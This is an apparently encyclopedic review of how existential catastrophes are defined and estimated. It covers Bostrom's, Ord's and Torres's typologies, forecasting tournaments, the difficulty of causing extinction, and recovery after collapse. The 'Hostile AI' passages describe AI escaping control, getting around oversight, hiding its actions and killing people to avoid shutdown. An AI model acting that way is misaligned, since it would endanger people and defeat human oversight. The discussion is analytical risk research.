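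The definitions also differ on permanence. Suppose that, after a collapse, the survivors have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever rebuilding civilisation. Ord would call this an existential catastrophe, because he includes cases with a remote chance of recovery. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats a low chance of recovery as a high risk of irreversible collapse, but not as proof that the collapse is irreversible. If the survivors did rebuild, Ord could still say that the catastrophe had been existential, while under the paper's 2026 definition the collapse would never have been irreversible.

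### Overlaps and gaps

The 2013 scheme sorts every possible history into exactly one class if each of its questions has a definite answer, but the question about survival doesn't always have one. A humanity that stagnates on Earth for a billion years will still die out before reaching maturity, when the planet becomes uninhabitable. On a literal reading, permanent stagnation therefore usually ends in premature extinction, so the two classes overlap.

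One solution is to classify a catastrophe by whatever first closes off the good futures. In Cotton-Barratt and Ord's example of a totalitarian regime that lasts until a supervolcano kills everyone, this would be the takeover rather than the eruption. The rule gives sensible results and fits Ord's emphasis on what gets locked in, but Bostrom's definitions don't include it.

The 2002 scheme has a larger gap. It has no clear place for a flourishing posthuman civilisation that suddenly falls to a coup and becomes a permanent tyranny. Humanity survives, so this isn't a bang, and it did become posthuman, so it isn't a crunch. The civilisation had realised much more than a narrow band of what was desirable, which seems to rule out a shriek, and the change was too fast for a whimper. Bostrom includes "something unforeseen" in each list of scenarios, but this covers unforeseen causes, not outcomes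 that fall between the categories. In the 2013 scheme, the coup counts as subsequent ruination.

Ord's categories leave fewer gaps, because any existential catastrophe that spares both people and civilisation counts as a dystopia. But this stretches the word, since few people would call it a dystopia if humanity irrevocably gave up further technological progress and life stayed about as pleasant as it is now. The EA Forum entry defines a dystopia as "a civilization devoid of most value", which fits this case only if one measures value against what humanity could have achieved.

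*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* does not present its endpoints as exclusive or exhaustive. Extinction can also count as a permanent loss of human agency, because dead people have no influence. The total risk therefore depends on how much the endpoints overlap. Suppose that, after some AI disaster, there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction, a 15 per cent chance of irreversible collapse and a 20 per cent chance of permanent disempowerment. If the three never overlap, the chance of at least one is 45 per cent. If every extinction also counts as a collapse, and every collapse as disempowerment, it is 20 per cent. Multiplying the chances of avoiding each endpoint and subtracting the result from 100 per cent gives about 39 per cent, but this is correct only if the endpoints are independent, which the paper does not assume.

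The endpoints also leave out some futures in Ord's dystopia category, such as one in which people keep control of AI and freely use it to build a world of almost no value. A human dictator who rules through AI is a borderline case, because a few humans would still have a great deal of influence and the paper's measure of human agency leaves open how influence has to be distributed among people.

None of the four schemes has a separate category for suffering. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* uses "suffering catastrophe" for an event or process involving suffering on an astronomical scale, and shows that such events cut across Ord's categories. An AI system that killed everyone might then run huge numbers of simulations containing beings that suffer. Both this and an asteroid impact that left the Earth lifeless would count as extinction, but the AI outcome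 might be far worse. Some suffering catastrophes might not be existential. If a quarter of the universe were full of suffering and the rest full of happiness, some people would still think humanity had fulfilled its potential.

### Descriptive and normative categories

Bostrom remarked that the first two of his 2013 classes, human extinction and permanent stagnation, are descriptive, while flawed realisation and subsequent ruination are normative. People with very different values can agree that humanity has died out or that its technology never reached maturity, but they need to agree roughly on what is valuable before they can agree that a mature civilisation has wasted most of the possible value. If the civilisation consists of blissful minds that never do anything, some people will consider it close to ideal and others a flawed realisation.

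The 2002 scheme had the same difficulty. Bostrom wrote that nobody can tell which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what is desirable, although he thought some would count on most reasonable views. For example, many people alive today would like to live long enough to become posthuman. If a desirable future must include as many of them as possible, a transition that comes after nearly all of them have died is a shriek. Without a breakthrough in life extension or widespread use of cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later), even a smooth transition eighty years from now would then be a major existential risk. Bostrom left open whether to define "desirable" this way.

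Even in the descriptive classes, people can agree about what happened but disagree about whether it was a catastrophe. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, points out that an anarcho-primitivist might think humanity will fulfil its potential by going back to hunting and gathering. Such a person could agree with Bostrom that humanity had permanently stagnated, and welcome it.

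The extinction category also depends on a value judgement, though a less controversial one. Bostrom notes that his definition of a bang assumes that being alive is not worse than not existing. If it were worse, he wouldn't count voluntary collective suicide as an existential disaster. *Venn diagrams* brings values into the definition of extinction by excluding cases where humanity gives way to descendants "which we'd be happy to be replaced by".

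The distinction is still useful for estimating risks. Two forecasters with opposite moral views can compare their probabilities for extinction or permanent stagnation, because they are forecasting the same thing. For flawed realisation, one may give a higher probability only because she has stricter standards for a good future.

Classifying permanent disempowerment depends on both facts and values. Whether people can still change the aims of the systems that run their world is largely a factual question, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that deciding which forms of influence matter, and whose interests count, involves value judgements. Someone might also agree that humanity has lost all influence but think it is better off as a result. The paper therefore counts a loss of agency as existential only if it is extensive and permanent enough to curtail humanity's future potential.

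### Torres's objections

Torres also criticises the grid of scope and severity that Bostrom uses to separate existential risks from smaller ones. *A New Typology of Risks* (Torres, 2015) mainly discusses the version that Bostrom published with Milan Ćirković in 2008, which has four scopes (personal, local, global and transgenerational) and three levels of severity (imperceptible, endurable and terminal).

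Torres's main objection is that the scopes mix space with time. "Personal", "local" and "global" describe how widely a harm spreads, while "transgenerational" also describes how long it lasts. A survivable mutation that one person passes to her descendants indefinitely is a harm that is personal at first but also transgenerational, and the grid has no box for this combination.

The levels of severity have problems as well. "Terminal" covers permanent and drastic reductions in quality of life as well as death, so someone can survive a terminal event. And an imperceptible harm is just a very mild endurable one, so Torres thinks it shouldn't have its own column.

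Torres's replacement classifies harms by how many people they affect at any one time, whether they last beyond a few generations, and whether they are terminal in the ordinary sense. Ageing, which was awkward to place on the grid, counts as global and terminal but not transgenerational, because it kills every individual without ending the population. Existential risks are the global, transgenerational risks that are either terminal or drastic enough to permanently curtail humanity's potential. Torres had earlier suggested reserving the term for terminal events, but came to think that it should also cover the worst survivable ones, because nobody can recover or learn from them.

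Bostrom's 2013 grid predates this criticism but avoids part of it. It replaces "terminal" with "crushing", and people can survive a crushing harm. But it keeps the "imperceptible" column and still puts space and time on a single axis. One could defend the axis by saying that it counts everyone a harm ever affects, so a mutation with thousands of victims over the centuries isn't personal. This would fit Bostrom's 2002 definition of scope as the size of the group at risk, but not the ordinary meaning of labels such as "local".

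Both systems place existential catastrophes among the harms that affect everyone permanently, so for these catastrophes it makes little difference which one is used. But Torres's version separates catastrophes that leave survivors from those that don't, which is close to Ord's distinction between failed continuation and extinction.

A more serious objection concerns who has to survive. In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, Torres imagines that scientists upload the mind of a religious extremist to a computer. The mind copies itself many times, and the copies become superintelligent, destroy humanity, settle the cosmos and live happily. Earth-originating intelligent life has survived and, by transhumanist standards, realised its potential. Bostrom's definition therefore apparently doesn't count the violent death of every human in this case as an existential catastrophe.

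Torres tentatively suggests defining the victims as the current population or any future population "that we care about". This definition gives the intended answer for the extremist's copies, and it allows humanity to evolve into a better species without that counting as a catastrophe. But it makes extinction depend on values, which removes the main advantage of a descriptive category. It also leaves unclear who "we" are, since the extremist's followers might care about the copies a great deal.

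### One cause in several categories

Bostrom's 2002 discussion of badly programmed superintelligence shows how one cause can lead to several outcomes. He first lists it among the bangs, imagining that programmers mistakenly give the first superintelligence goals that lead it to annihilate humanity. For example, someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked.

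The superintelligence appears again among the shrieks as "flawed superintelligence", which takes over the world and carries out the faulty goals it was given. Bostrom doesn't say whether any humans survive, and the two entries could describe the same event. If the calculating device counts as Earth-originating intelligent life, then intelligent life hasn't died out, and the example isn't strictly a bang. It would be a shriek if the device also counts as a form of posthumanity.

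A footnote adds a third possibility, in which the superintelligence doesn't destroy humanity but holds it back indefinitely. Bostrom questions whether this could be a "whimper", because the machine would have to be too limited to count as a form of posthumanity. Otherwise the outcome would be a shriek. "Whimper" is almost certainly a slip for "crunch", because the footnote belongs to the list of crunches and a whimper requires a posthuman civilisation, which this scenario excludes.

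The same programming error could therefore lead to a bang, a shriek or a crunch, depending on what kind of thing the machine is and what it does to people. In the 2013 scheme, the corresponding outcomes are extinction, flawed realisation and plateauing.

A shriek can also come from a superintelligence that works exactly as its owners intended. Bostrom describes a small group of people who control the first superintelligence, choose its goals and use it to impose their peculiar values on the world. Classifying an outcome as a shriek therefore doesn't show whether the programmers made a mistake or the owners got what they wanted.

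## Premature extinction

Bostrom's 2013 class of human extinction covers only extinction before technological maturity. It excludes a civilisation that dies out after billions of good years, and also one that destroys itself a week after reaching maturity. If that second civilisation had good prospects, its end would count as subsequent ruination, another of Bostrom's classes. A war that wiped out humanity could therefore belong to either class, depending on whether it broke out just before or just after maturity.

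Descendants who belong to another species still count as humanity in the broad sense. An unrelated intelligent species that evolved after humans had died out is harder to classify, because Bostrom's wording seems to include it, yet he treats the death of the human species as extinction. He thinks it far from certain that a replacement would evolve, especially if the disaster also killed the great apes, as many such disasters would. Even if a new species evolved, it might lack the qualities people have reason to value.

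Another borderline case is a group of survivors too small to persist. Suppose a disaster leaves forty people, none of whom can have children. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts the species as extinct only when the last of them dies. Whether extinction is inevitable before then depends on human biology and on what technology the survivors still have. If they cannot restore their fertility, the existential catastrophe has already happened on Ord's view, because he dates it to the point of no return.

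### Why benign extinctions count

Bostrom counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, although he accepts that some would be relatively benign according to some theories of value. His definition doesn't require the event to be bad all things considered, but he expects it usually would be.

This lets people use the category before they agree about ethics. Bostrom compares "existential risk" to "democracy". Some borderline cases of democracy require a value judgement, but no value judgement is needed to see that a black hole isn't a democracy. He adds that a religious believer might welcome an apocalypse as God's just punishment. The apocalypse would still be an existential catastrophe, though perhaps one with a different moral status.

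The rule is stricter than the one Bostrom used in 2002, which wouldn't have counted voluntary collective suicide as an existential catastrophe if being alive were worse than not existing. By 2013 he thought humanity should ideally have the means to end itself painlessly, in the unlikely case that it chose to do so after long and careful deliberation. But if it made that choice before reaching maturity, the result would be an existential catastrophe under his scheme, even if the choice was right.

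*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* instead classifies biological extinction as existential on the assumption that it would also end humanity's prospects, and allows for a different classification if successors could preserve those prospects. This approach stays closer to the reason for caring about extinction, but applying it requires first deciding which successors would be adequate.

### What it would take to leave no survivors

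A catastrophe that left fewer than 5,000 people alive would have to kill more than 99.9999 per cent of today's population. Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh points out in *Extinction of the human species* that such a catastrophe would have to reach people in nearly every environment on Earth, leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce, and defeat every attempt to respond.

The research organisation RAND (2024) assessed six hazards for the US Department of Homeland Security: artificial intelligence, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. Most of these could kill enormous numbers of people, but it is much harder to explain how they would kill the last few thousand survivors.

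**Asteroid impact.** The asteroid that probably killed the dinosaurs 66 million years ago was about ten kilometres across. Another of that size could block out sunlight and stop agriculture worldwide. Everyone would die only if food stores ran out everywhere before the sky cleared and people found nothing else to eat. Ord thinks the risk of extinction from such an impact would be high, while some researchers expect a few populations to survive. Astronomers have worked out the paths of about 95 per cent of asteroids more than a kilometre across, and Ord puts the chance that one hits the Earth in the next century at 1 in 120,000. The chance of extinction is lower, because an asteroid of one or two kilometres would be much less likely to kill everyone.

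The long survival of the genus *Homo* also suggests that natural risks are small. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used it to estimate that the annual chance of extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000, or roughly 1 in 8,700 per century. This evidence is weaker for modern civilisation, which depends on global supply chains that early humans didn't need and so may be more fragile in some ways. The record may also make the past look safer than it was, because only a species that has survived can study its own history.

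To cause extinction, a pandemic, whether engineered or natural, would need to infect nearly everyone and either kill almost all of them or make them infertile. The 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's population. Epidemics that Europeans brought to the Americas may have killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population, but even these left many survivors. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that describes a plausible way for a natural pandemic alone to cause extinction.

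Deliberate design could remove some of the limits on natural diseases. An engineered agent might spread for so long before causing symptoms that most people were infected before anyone noticed. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at creating "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life. They feared that such bacteria could evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and so threaten the food supply as well.

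*Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025) describes an attempt by RAND scientist Michael Vermeer and his team to work out how AI could kill everyone. Vermeer calculates that a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. The team concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably kill close to 100 per cent of people, but that killing everyone would also require a way to reach communities that isolated themselves. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the likelihood of extinction caused mainly by a biological weapon "extremely low", though they don't rule it out.

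The greatest danger from nuclear war is that smoke from burning cities could reach the upper atmosphere, dim the sun for years and ruin harvests. Xia and colleagues estimate that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. Reisner and colleagues expect less soot and a milder effect. Even under the highest of these estimates, about 3 billion people would survive.

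Vermeer's team considered a case in which AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. They thought some people would probably survive, because the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs and the fallout couldn't cover all usable farmland. Extinction would probably require a second disaster that the weakened survivors couldn't handle. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks such combinations are realistic, but that total extinction would still be very hard to cause, even with several threats together.

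**Hostile AI.** An AI system could kill people without hating them. It might treat human oversight as an obstacle, get around it, and then alter the Earth's environment for its own purposes, regardless of whether people could survive. To cause extinction, the system would have to escape human control, gain enough physical power to reach or starve every population, and keep running after human society had collapsed.

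Vermeer's team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They found two routes that they couldn't dismiss: the combination of pathogens and the secret production of extremely potent greenhouse gases. A few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team thought that an AI system would need four things to succeed:

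- an objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to continue without human support

The first requirement seems too strong. A system that changed the climate to suit its machines could kill everyone without having extinction as an objective. The other three are harder to dispute, because a plan that depends on human workers fails once they die or refuse to cooperate.

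Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* makes a different objection, that an AI system would have no need to hurry once people had permanently lost control. It could spend millions of years finding the last isolated communities, and historical genocides show how easily a power that controls a population can kill it, even with simple technology. This answers the point about isolated survivors well, but it assumes the AI system has already taken over, which is where most of the difficulty lies. It also makes extinction a late consequence of a catastrophe that began with the loss of control.

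Whether AI systems would cause human extinction depends on their motives as well as their abilities. Some forecasters in a 2022 tournament argued that AI systems would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill millions of people in remote places, and might look for resources in space instead. Others replied that such systems might kill people to avoid being shut down, or use up the resources that people need to live.

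### How definitions change the forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 169 participants. According to Bridget Williams and the institute, 89 of them were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The others were experts on the risks or related subjects.

The tournament defined extinction as the human population falling below 5,000, whether or not it later recovered. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. If 4,000 people survived a pandemic and their descendants repopulated the Earth, this would be extinction by the tournament's definition but not in the biological sense, and perhaps it would not be an existential catastrophe either.

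A "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that perhaps nothing in recorded history qualifies. The Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20 per cent of the world's population, but over several decades.

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and the chance of extinction at 6 per cent. The median superforecaster's figures were 9 and 1 per cent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did little to change either group's views.

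The following table shows the superforecasters' medians by cause, which the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar set beside Ord's estimates.

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
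| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 0.01% |
| All causes | 9.05% | 1% | 16.7% |

Priorities can differ depending on whether risks are ranked by their chance of causing mass death or extinction. Superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. They thought natural pathogens slightly more likely than engineered ones to kill a tenth of humanity, but much less likely to kill nearly everyone.

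AI experts gave higher figures for AI than the superforecasters did, at 12 per cent for catastrophe and 3 per cent for extinction. A follow-up survey asked participants to estimate the risk of extinction by 2100 if AI able to replace human labour cheaply arrived by 2070. Under this assumption, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the experts' from 2 to 6 per cent. The forecasts are old for such a fast-moving field. Participants stopped updating them in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

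Nobody can yet check forecasts for 2100, so the tournament rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. The people who did this best tended to give lower estimates of risk. But superforecasters are a small group who often discuss forecasts with one another, so they may just have been good at guessing each other's opinions.

Surveys of AI researchers have used a broader definition. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published on AI. Respondents estimated the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of them put it at 10 per cent or more. The paper discusses these answers under a heading about human extinction, but a respondent who expected everyone to survive under permanent machine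 rule could also have given a high number.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a more recent survey, from May and June 2026. If AI progress is slow up to 2030, the median expert sees a 2 per cent chance that AI causes the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. If progress is rapid, so that AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the figure is 10 per cent. Under rapid progress, the median forecast for a catastrophe of that size from any cause is 15 per cent. These are forecasts of mass death, so they are comparable with the tournament's catastrophe figures, not its extinction figures.

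### Ord's one in six

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within the next hundred years, which he offers as a guide to the right order of magnitude. Most of that risk is from AI whose values don't match humanity's, which he gives a one in ten chance of causing such a catastrophe. The one in ten figure covers unrecoverable collapse and dystopia as well as extinction, although ÓhÉigeartaigh describes it as a likelihood of extinction.

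Ord's one in six is the chance of existential catastrophe, which includes more than extinction, so comparing it with the experts' 6 per cent for extinction does not show that he is almost three times as pessimistic. Someone who saw a 6 per cent chance of extinction and an 11 per cent chance that humanity survives in a permanently ruined state would agree with both estimates. Ord's estimate also runs to 2120, twenty years longer than the experts'.

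Some outcomes would count as extinction in the tournament but not as existential catastrophes under Ord's definition, so his definition isn't strictly broader than the tournament's, although the institute describes it that way. One is a population that falls to 4,000 and then recovers. Another is a future in which people willingly give way to successors that Ord would include in humanity.

Some of the disagreement is nevertheless real. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at about 3.3 per cent. The superforecasters put the chance of an engineered pathogen killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 0.8 per cent. A pandemic that caused permanent collapse would almost certainly kill more than that, so the broader definition can't explain the whole gap. It is harder to tell how much of the gap the definition explains for AI, because an AI dystopia might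 count as an existential catastrophe without killing anyone.

Similar estimates can also refer to different outcomes. A 2008 survey of experts on global catastrophic risks gave a median of 19 per cent for human extinction by 2100, which is close to Ord's total but covers a narrower outcome. The British government's Stern Review of climate economics assumed a 0.1 per cent annual chance of extinction, or about 9.5 per cent over a century. It used the figure to decide how much weight to give future costs and benefits, not as a forecast based on particular threats.

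### Could AI systems be humanity's survivors?

If an AI system killed every human and went on to build its own civilisation, intelligent life that originated on Earth would still exist. Torres used a similar case, involving copies of an uploaded mind, to criticise Bostrom's definition. Sauchelli asks in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* whether some AI systems could count as "us". Writers on AI risk need a concept of humanity that includes some of our descendants but excludes dangerous machines, and Sauchelli finds that they rarely spell one out.

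Whether humanity could continue as machines depends partly on what people are. According to animalism, each person is a biological organism. An animalist can accept that humanity might continue through a new species descended from *Homo sapiens*, but a machine that isn't an organism can't be one of us. On this view, if such machines killed everyone, humanity would be extinct even if the machines thought and felt like people.

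According to the psychological approach, a person is a mind or self. Its supporters often argue that if a brain transplant moved someone's memories and character into another body, many people would say that the person had moved too. Whether a machine could be one of us then depends on what minds require. Ordinary computers are excluded if consciousness needs living tissue, but if it depends only on how a system works, as functionalists believe, some AI systems might have everything that makes us what we are. Sauchelli suggests that they could be our "exceptionally gifted brethren".

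Sauchelli also imagines that the environment deteriorates so badly that people can survive only by gradually replacing everything except their brains or nervous systems with artificial parts. Animalism seems to imply that this would be extinction, because the original organisms wouldn't persist. Yet many people who worry about existential risk would probably call it survival. The example makes it hard to insist that survival requires a fully biological body. But it doesn't show that an AI system built from scratch is one of us, because the people in the example keep their brains and their lives continue through the change.

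Other arguments for machine successors are based on what the machines could preserve. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, records the argument that machines could carry life from Earth and humanity's legacy into space even if biological humans died. Another suggestion is to send human knowledge and DNA into space as a time capsule. Machines that continued human science and art might be successors, but a time capsule would only be a record of an extinct species unless something later used it to create new people.

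Bostrom's reason for using the broad sense also supports including some machines. He sees no reason to think that the boundaries of a biological species match what is valuable. If a human descendant with a different body can belong to humanity, the material a mind is made of needs some further importance before it can exclude an AI system. (Successors without consciousness raise a separate problem about what their survival would be worth.)

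One objection is that biology may matter. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns proposes that humanity consists of human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, partly because people may care that human bodies continue and achieve things. Sauchelli replies that this kind of kinship needs a stronger justification to guide practical choices. But Sauchelli also assumes that people care about humanity's future partly because it is theirs. If that attachment needs no further defence, it is unclear why an attachment to human bodies does.

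Another difficulty is deciding whether an AI system could count as a continuation of humanity. A newly built system wouldn't share the memories or plans of anyone who had died, but this can't be enough to exclude it, because humanity continues through children who don't share their parents' memories. Children do, however, have a biological and usually a cultural connection to earlier generations. Anyone who wants to include AI systems has to say what connection would be enough. If having learned from human writing is enough, even a system that murdered everyone might qualify.

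Sauchelli accepts that the violent destruction of all *Homo sapiens* could be a catastrophe even if the killers were themselves part of humanity. The survival of humanity in the broad sense would be no comfort to the victims. But if an unrelated pandemic killed all *Homo sapiens* and conscious AI systems survived after trying to help, a functionalist might reasonably regard their survival as better for humanity than leaving nobody.

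Sauchelli doubts that AI systems, at least of the current kind, can belong to humanity, because he isn't convinced that the kind of consciousness that characterises people is possible in digital form. He adds that they might still deserve moral consideration, as animals do. If he is right about consciousness, humanity would have died out in a future with only such machines. If he is wrong, the same future might not count as extinction, and whether it was an existential catastrophe would depend on what the machines did with it.

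## Permanent collapse and stagnation

In Bostrom's 2013 classification, permanent stagnation covers futures in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. Two of its forms, unrecovered collapse and recurrent collapse, involve losing existing technology. In the third, plateauing, technology stops improving.

### Global collapse and permanent collapse

Scholars of the ancient world often use "collapse" for something much milder. Roman, in *Theories and Models*, cites Joseph Tainter's definition of collapse as a rapid and significant loss of a society's established social and political complexity. UBC's *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?* points out that a collapse under this kind of definition isn't necessarily bad. The colonial empires of the mid-twentieth century collapsed in this sense, and most people are glad they did.

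The EA Forum's definition of collapse, as Grilo (2023) edited it, requires a drastic fall in population or complexity across essentially the whole world for an extended period, but the fall need not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats duration and recoverability separately, because a society could go without industry for centuries and still be able to rebuild it. A society could also recover without restoring today's institutions.

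According to *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009), a local collapse has little effect on humanity's future if other advanced societies survive, and every collapse in history has been local. A global collapse is an existential catastrophe only if nobody can ever rebuild an advanced global civilisation. Bostrom found it "hard to think of a plausible collapse" that people would survive but could never rebuild from.

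"Recovery" has no standard definition. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* proposes that a civilisation has recovered when it regains technology up to, but not beyond, the level at which it could cause its own collapse. A society just short of building nuclear weapons might count as recovered, but it would still have to live through the nuclear age again, so a high chance of recovery in this sense doesn't guarantee a high chance of a good future.

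For a global collapse to be permanent, three things have to be true:

- Enough people survive to keep the species going. Otherwise the outcome is extinction.
- Something prevents their descendants from rebuilding.
- The obstacle lasts for as long as humanity does.

### Would the survivors persist?

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* (2020), Luisa Rodriguez considered catastrophes that kill 50, 90 and 99.99 per cent of people. She thought extinction within a generation was unlikely in all three cases, though she was less confident about the last, which would leave about 800,000 survivors in a damaged and temporarily colder world.

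Leftover food and supplies would give survivors what Rodriguez calls a grace period to learn to farm and fish. Between one and two billion people are probably subsistence farmers already. But untrained people can die in places where others live well. More than 100 members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they didn't know the hunting techniques of the local Inuit.

Being scattered would be the survivors' best protection. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99<sup>800</sup>, or about 1 in 3,000. With eight groups of a million people and the same odds, the chance that all die out is 92 per cent. Rodriguez acknowledges that the calculation is too optimistic if one cause, such as a worldwide harvest failure, can destroy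 many groups at once.

She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. Even if she is wrong by a factor of ten, a catastrophe could kill nearly everyone without ending the species, so the claim that some people would survive is the easiest part of the argument to accept.

### What could prevent rebuilding?

In the worst case, survivors would lose both farming and industry and have to develop them again. Agriculture arose independently in several regions after the climate became stable about 11,700 years ago, so Rodriguez (2022) expects it to return quickly wherever the climate allows. Whether industry would return is harder to judge because the industrial revolution happened only once, and it then spread too fast for any other region to industrialise independently. Some historians think the Roman Empire and Song-dynasty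 China came close to industrialising, while others think Britain had a rare combination of coal, colonies, high wages and a culture of invention.

Industrial societies have already used up some of the most accessible deposits of fuel and ore, so a second industrial revolution would start with worse ones. In 2002, Bostrom listed this as a possible cause of permanent collapse, but added that surviving information about technology could make rebuilding easier. The philosopher William MacAskill (2022) pointed to an essay by Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding civilisation. Dartnell concludes there that reindustrialising without fossil fuels would be difficult.

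Rodriguez, whose research Dartnell supervised, is more hopeful because plenty of accessible coal remains. In 2018 a single surface mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons, twice Britain's output in 1850. This is good evidence that survivors could find coal if civilization collapsed soon. It doesn't show how fast they could dig it with simple tools, or how much would remain after another century of mining. They could also make charcoal, which is renewable and burns hotter than coal, but this takes a lot of woodland.

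A reader's comment on *Fruit picking as an existential risk* suggests that survivors who preserved solar technology might not need coal or oil, since solar electricity is now cheaper than electricity from coal. But that low price depends on factories and supply chains that the survivors would have lost.

Metals are less of a problem, because survivors could melt down scrap from abandoned cities. They could also save time by salvaging tools. The first precise metal screws took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement, but one good salvaged screw can help make many more. Sulphur, which the chemical industry needs for acids, would be harder to obtain than before, though people could extract it from pyrite, a common mineral. Rodriguez guesses that leftover goods would speed up recovery more than scarcer resources would slow it down. She is unsure, though, and estimates that the combined effect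 would make industrialisation between half and one and a half times as fast as it was originally.

People can lose useful skills even when they have examples in front of them. People on one of the Torres Islands, in Vanuatu, lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes and were trapped there for generations. Until 1824, builders had largely lost the Roman art of making concrete, although the Pantheon was still standing. Small groups are especially vulnerable because most pupils turn out slightly worse than their teacher, and a small group may have nobody who turns out better.

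Survivors of a modern collapse would have far more books than the Romans' successors did. The world has about 2.6 million libraries. Rodriguez counts about 80,000 of them in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war, so some of their books could last for centuries. Books could preserve the germ theory of disease, crop rotation and basic chemistry, though they are poor at teaching skills that people normally learn through practice.

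After the Second World War, the president of Harvard, James Conant, asked the university's chief librarian about microfilming the record of civilisation and burying copies around the country. The librarian drew up a plan for 500,000 volumes, but they dropped it, partly because they thought enough libraries in university towns would survive a nuclear war. Making such an archive understandable to people whose language and culture have changed may be harder than storing it. *Irrecoverable collapse*, an essay on humanity's prospects after a disaster, points out that researchers have found ways to store data for a very long time in quartz or DNA, but have done very little work on making an archive understandable.

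**A damaged climate.** By the time Rodriguez published her research in 2022, she had become less optimistic than when she wrote it, mainly because of climate change. Extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures might not return to today's levels for hundreds of thousands of years. This would hinder recovery at its first step, and libraries would be of limited help. To prevent recovery completely, however, the warming would have to make farming impractical everywhere, including in regions that are now too cold.

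**Small populations.** Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everyone depends on the survivors recovering. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, tested whether the population would return to its former size in three economic models:

- In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. After a disaster there is more land for each survivor, so numbers grow until they reach the old limit.
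- In the Barro–Becker model, parents respond to wages, wealth and the cost of raising children. A single disaster can permanently reduce the population, sometimes by a larger proportion than it killed.
- If social norms determine family size, people have no particular reason to have more children to make up for the dead.

If a disaster destroys half the population and half of everything else the economy uses, each survivor has as much land and machinery as before, so the economic reasons for having children don't change. In the models without a natural limit, the population then stays at half the size it would otherwise have been.

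*Population After a Catastrophe*, by a researcher at CEARCH, also casts doubt on the Malthusian model, because countries with abundant resources, such as Canada and Australia, now have low birth rates. If a billion people survived and each woman had four children who reached adulthood, the population would return to 8 billion in three generations. But people used to small families probably wouldn't suddenly want large ones. At the growth rates of the years 1000 to 1500, the same recovery would take about 2,000 years.

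A small population could take longer to rebuild because it would have fewer inventors and could support fewer specialised trades. But the world had only about a billion people in 1800, when Britain was already industrialising. And if industry disappeared, many of the conditions that lead people to have small families might disappear too. *Population After a Catastrophe* predicts that birth rates would rise again in a pre-industrial society. Low fertility is therefore a better explanation for a slow recovery than for a permanent collapse.

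### How long would the obstacles last?

A 10,000-year delay in rebuilding would affect hundreds of generations, but it wouldn't be permanent. To estimate the delay, Rodriguez assumed that an agricultural society takes about 10,000 years on average to industrialise. If only one history in ten would have industrialised as early as Britain did, the average rises to about 90,000 years. She then guessed that surviving goods, knowledge, people and institutions would make a second industrialisation between 3 and 90 times as fast. That gives a delay of 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 years on the pessimistic assumption about Britain.

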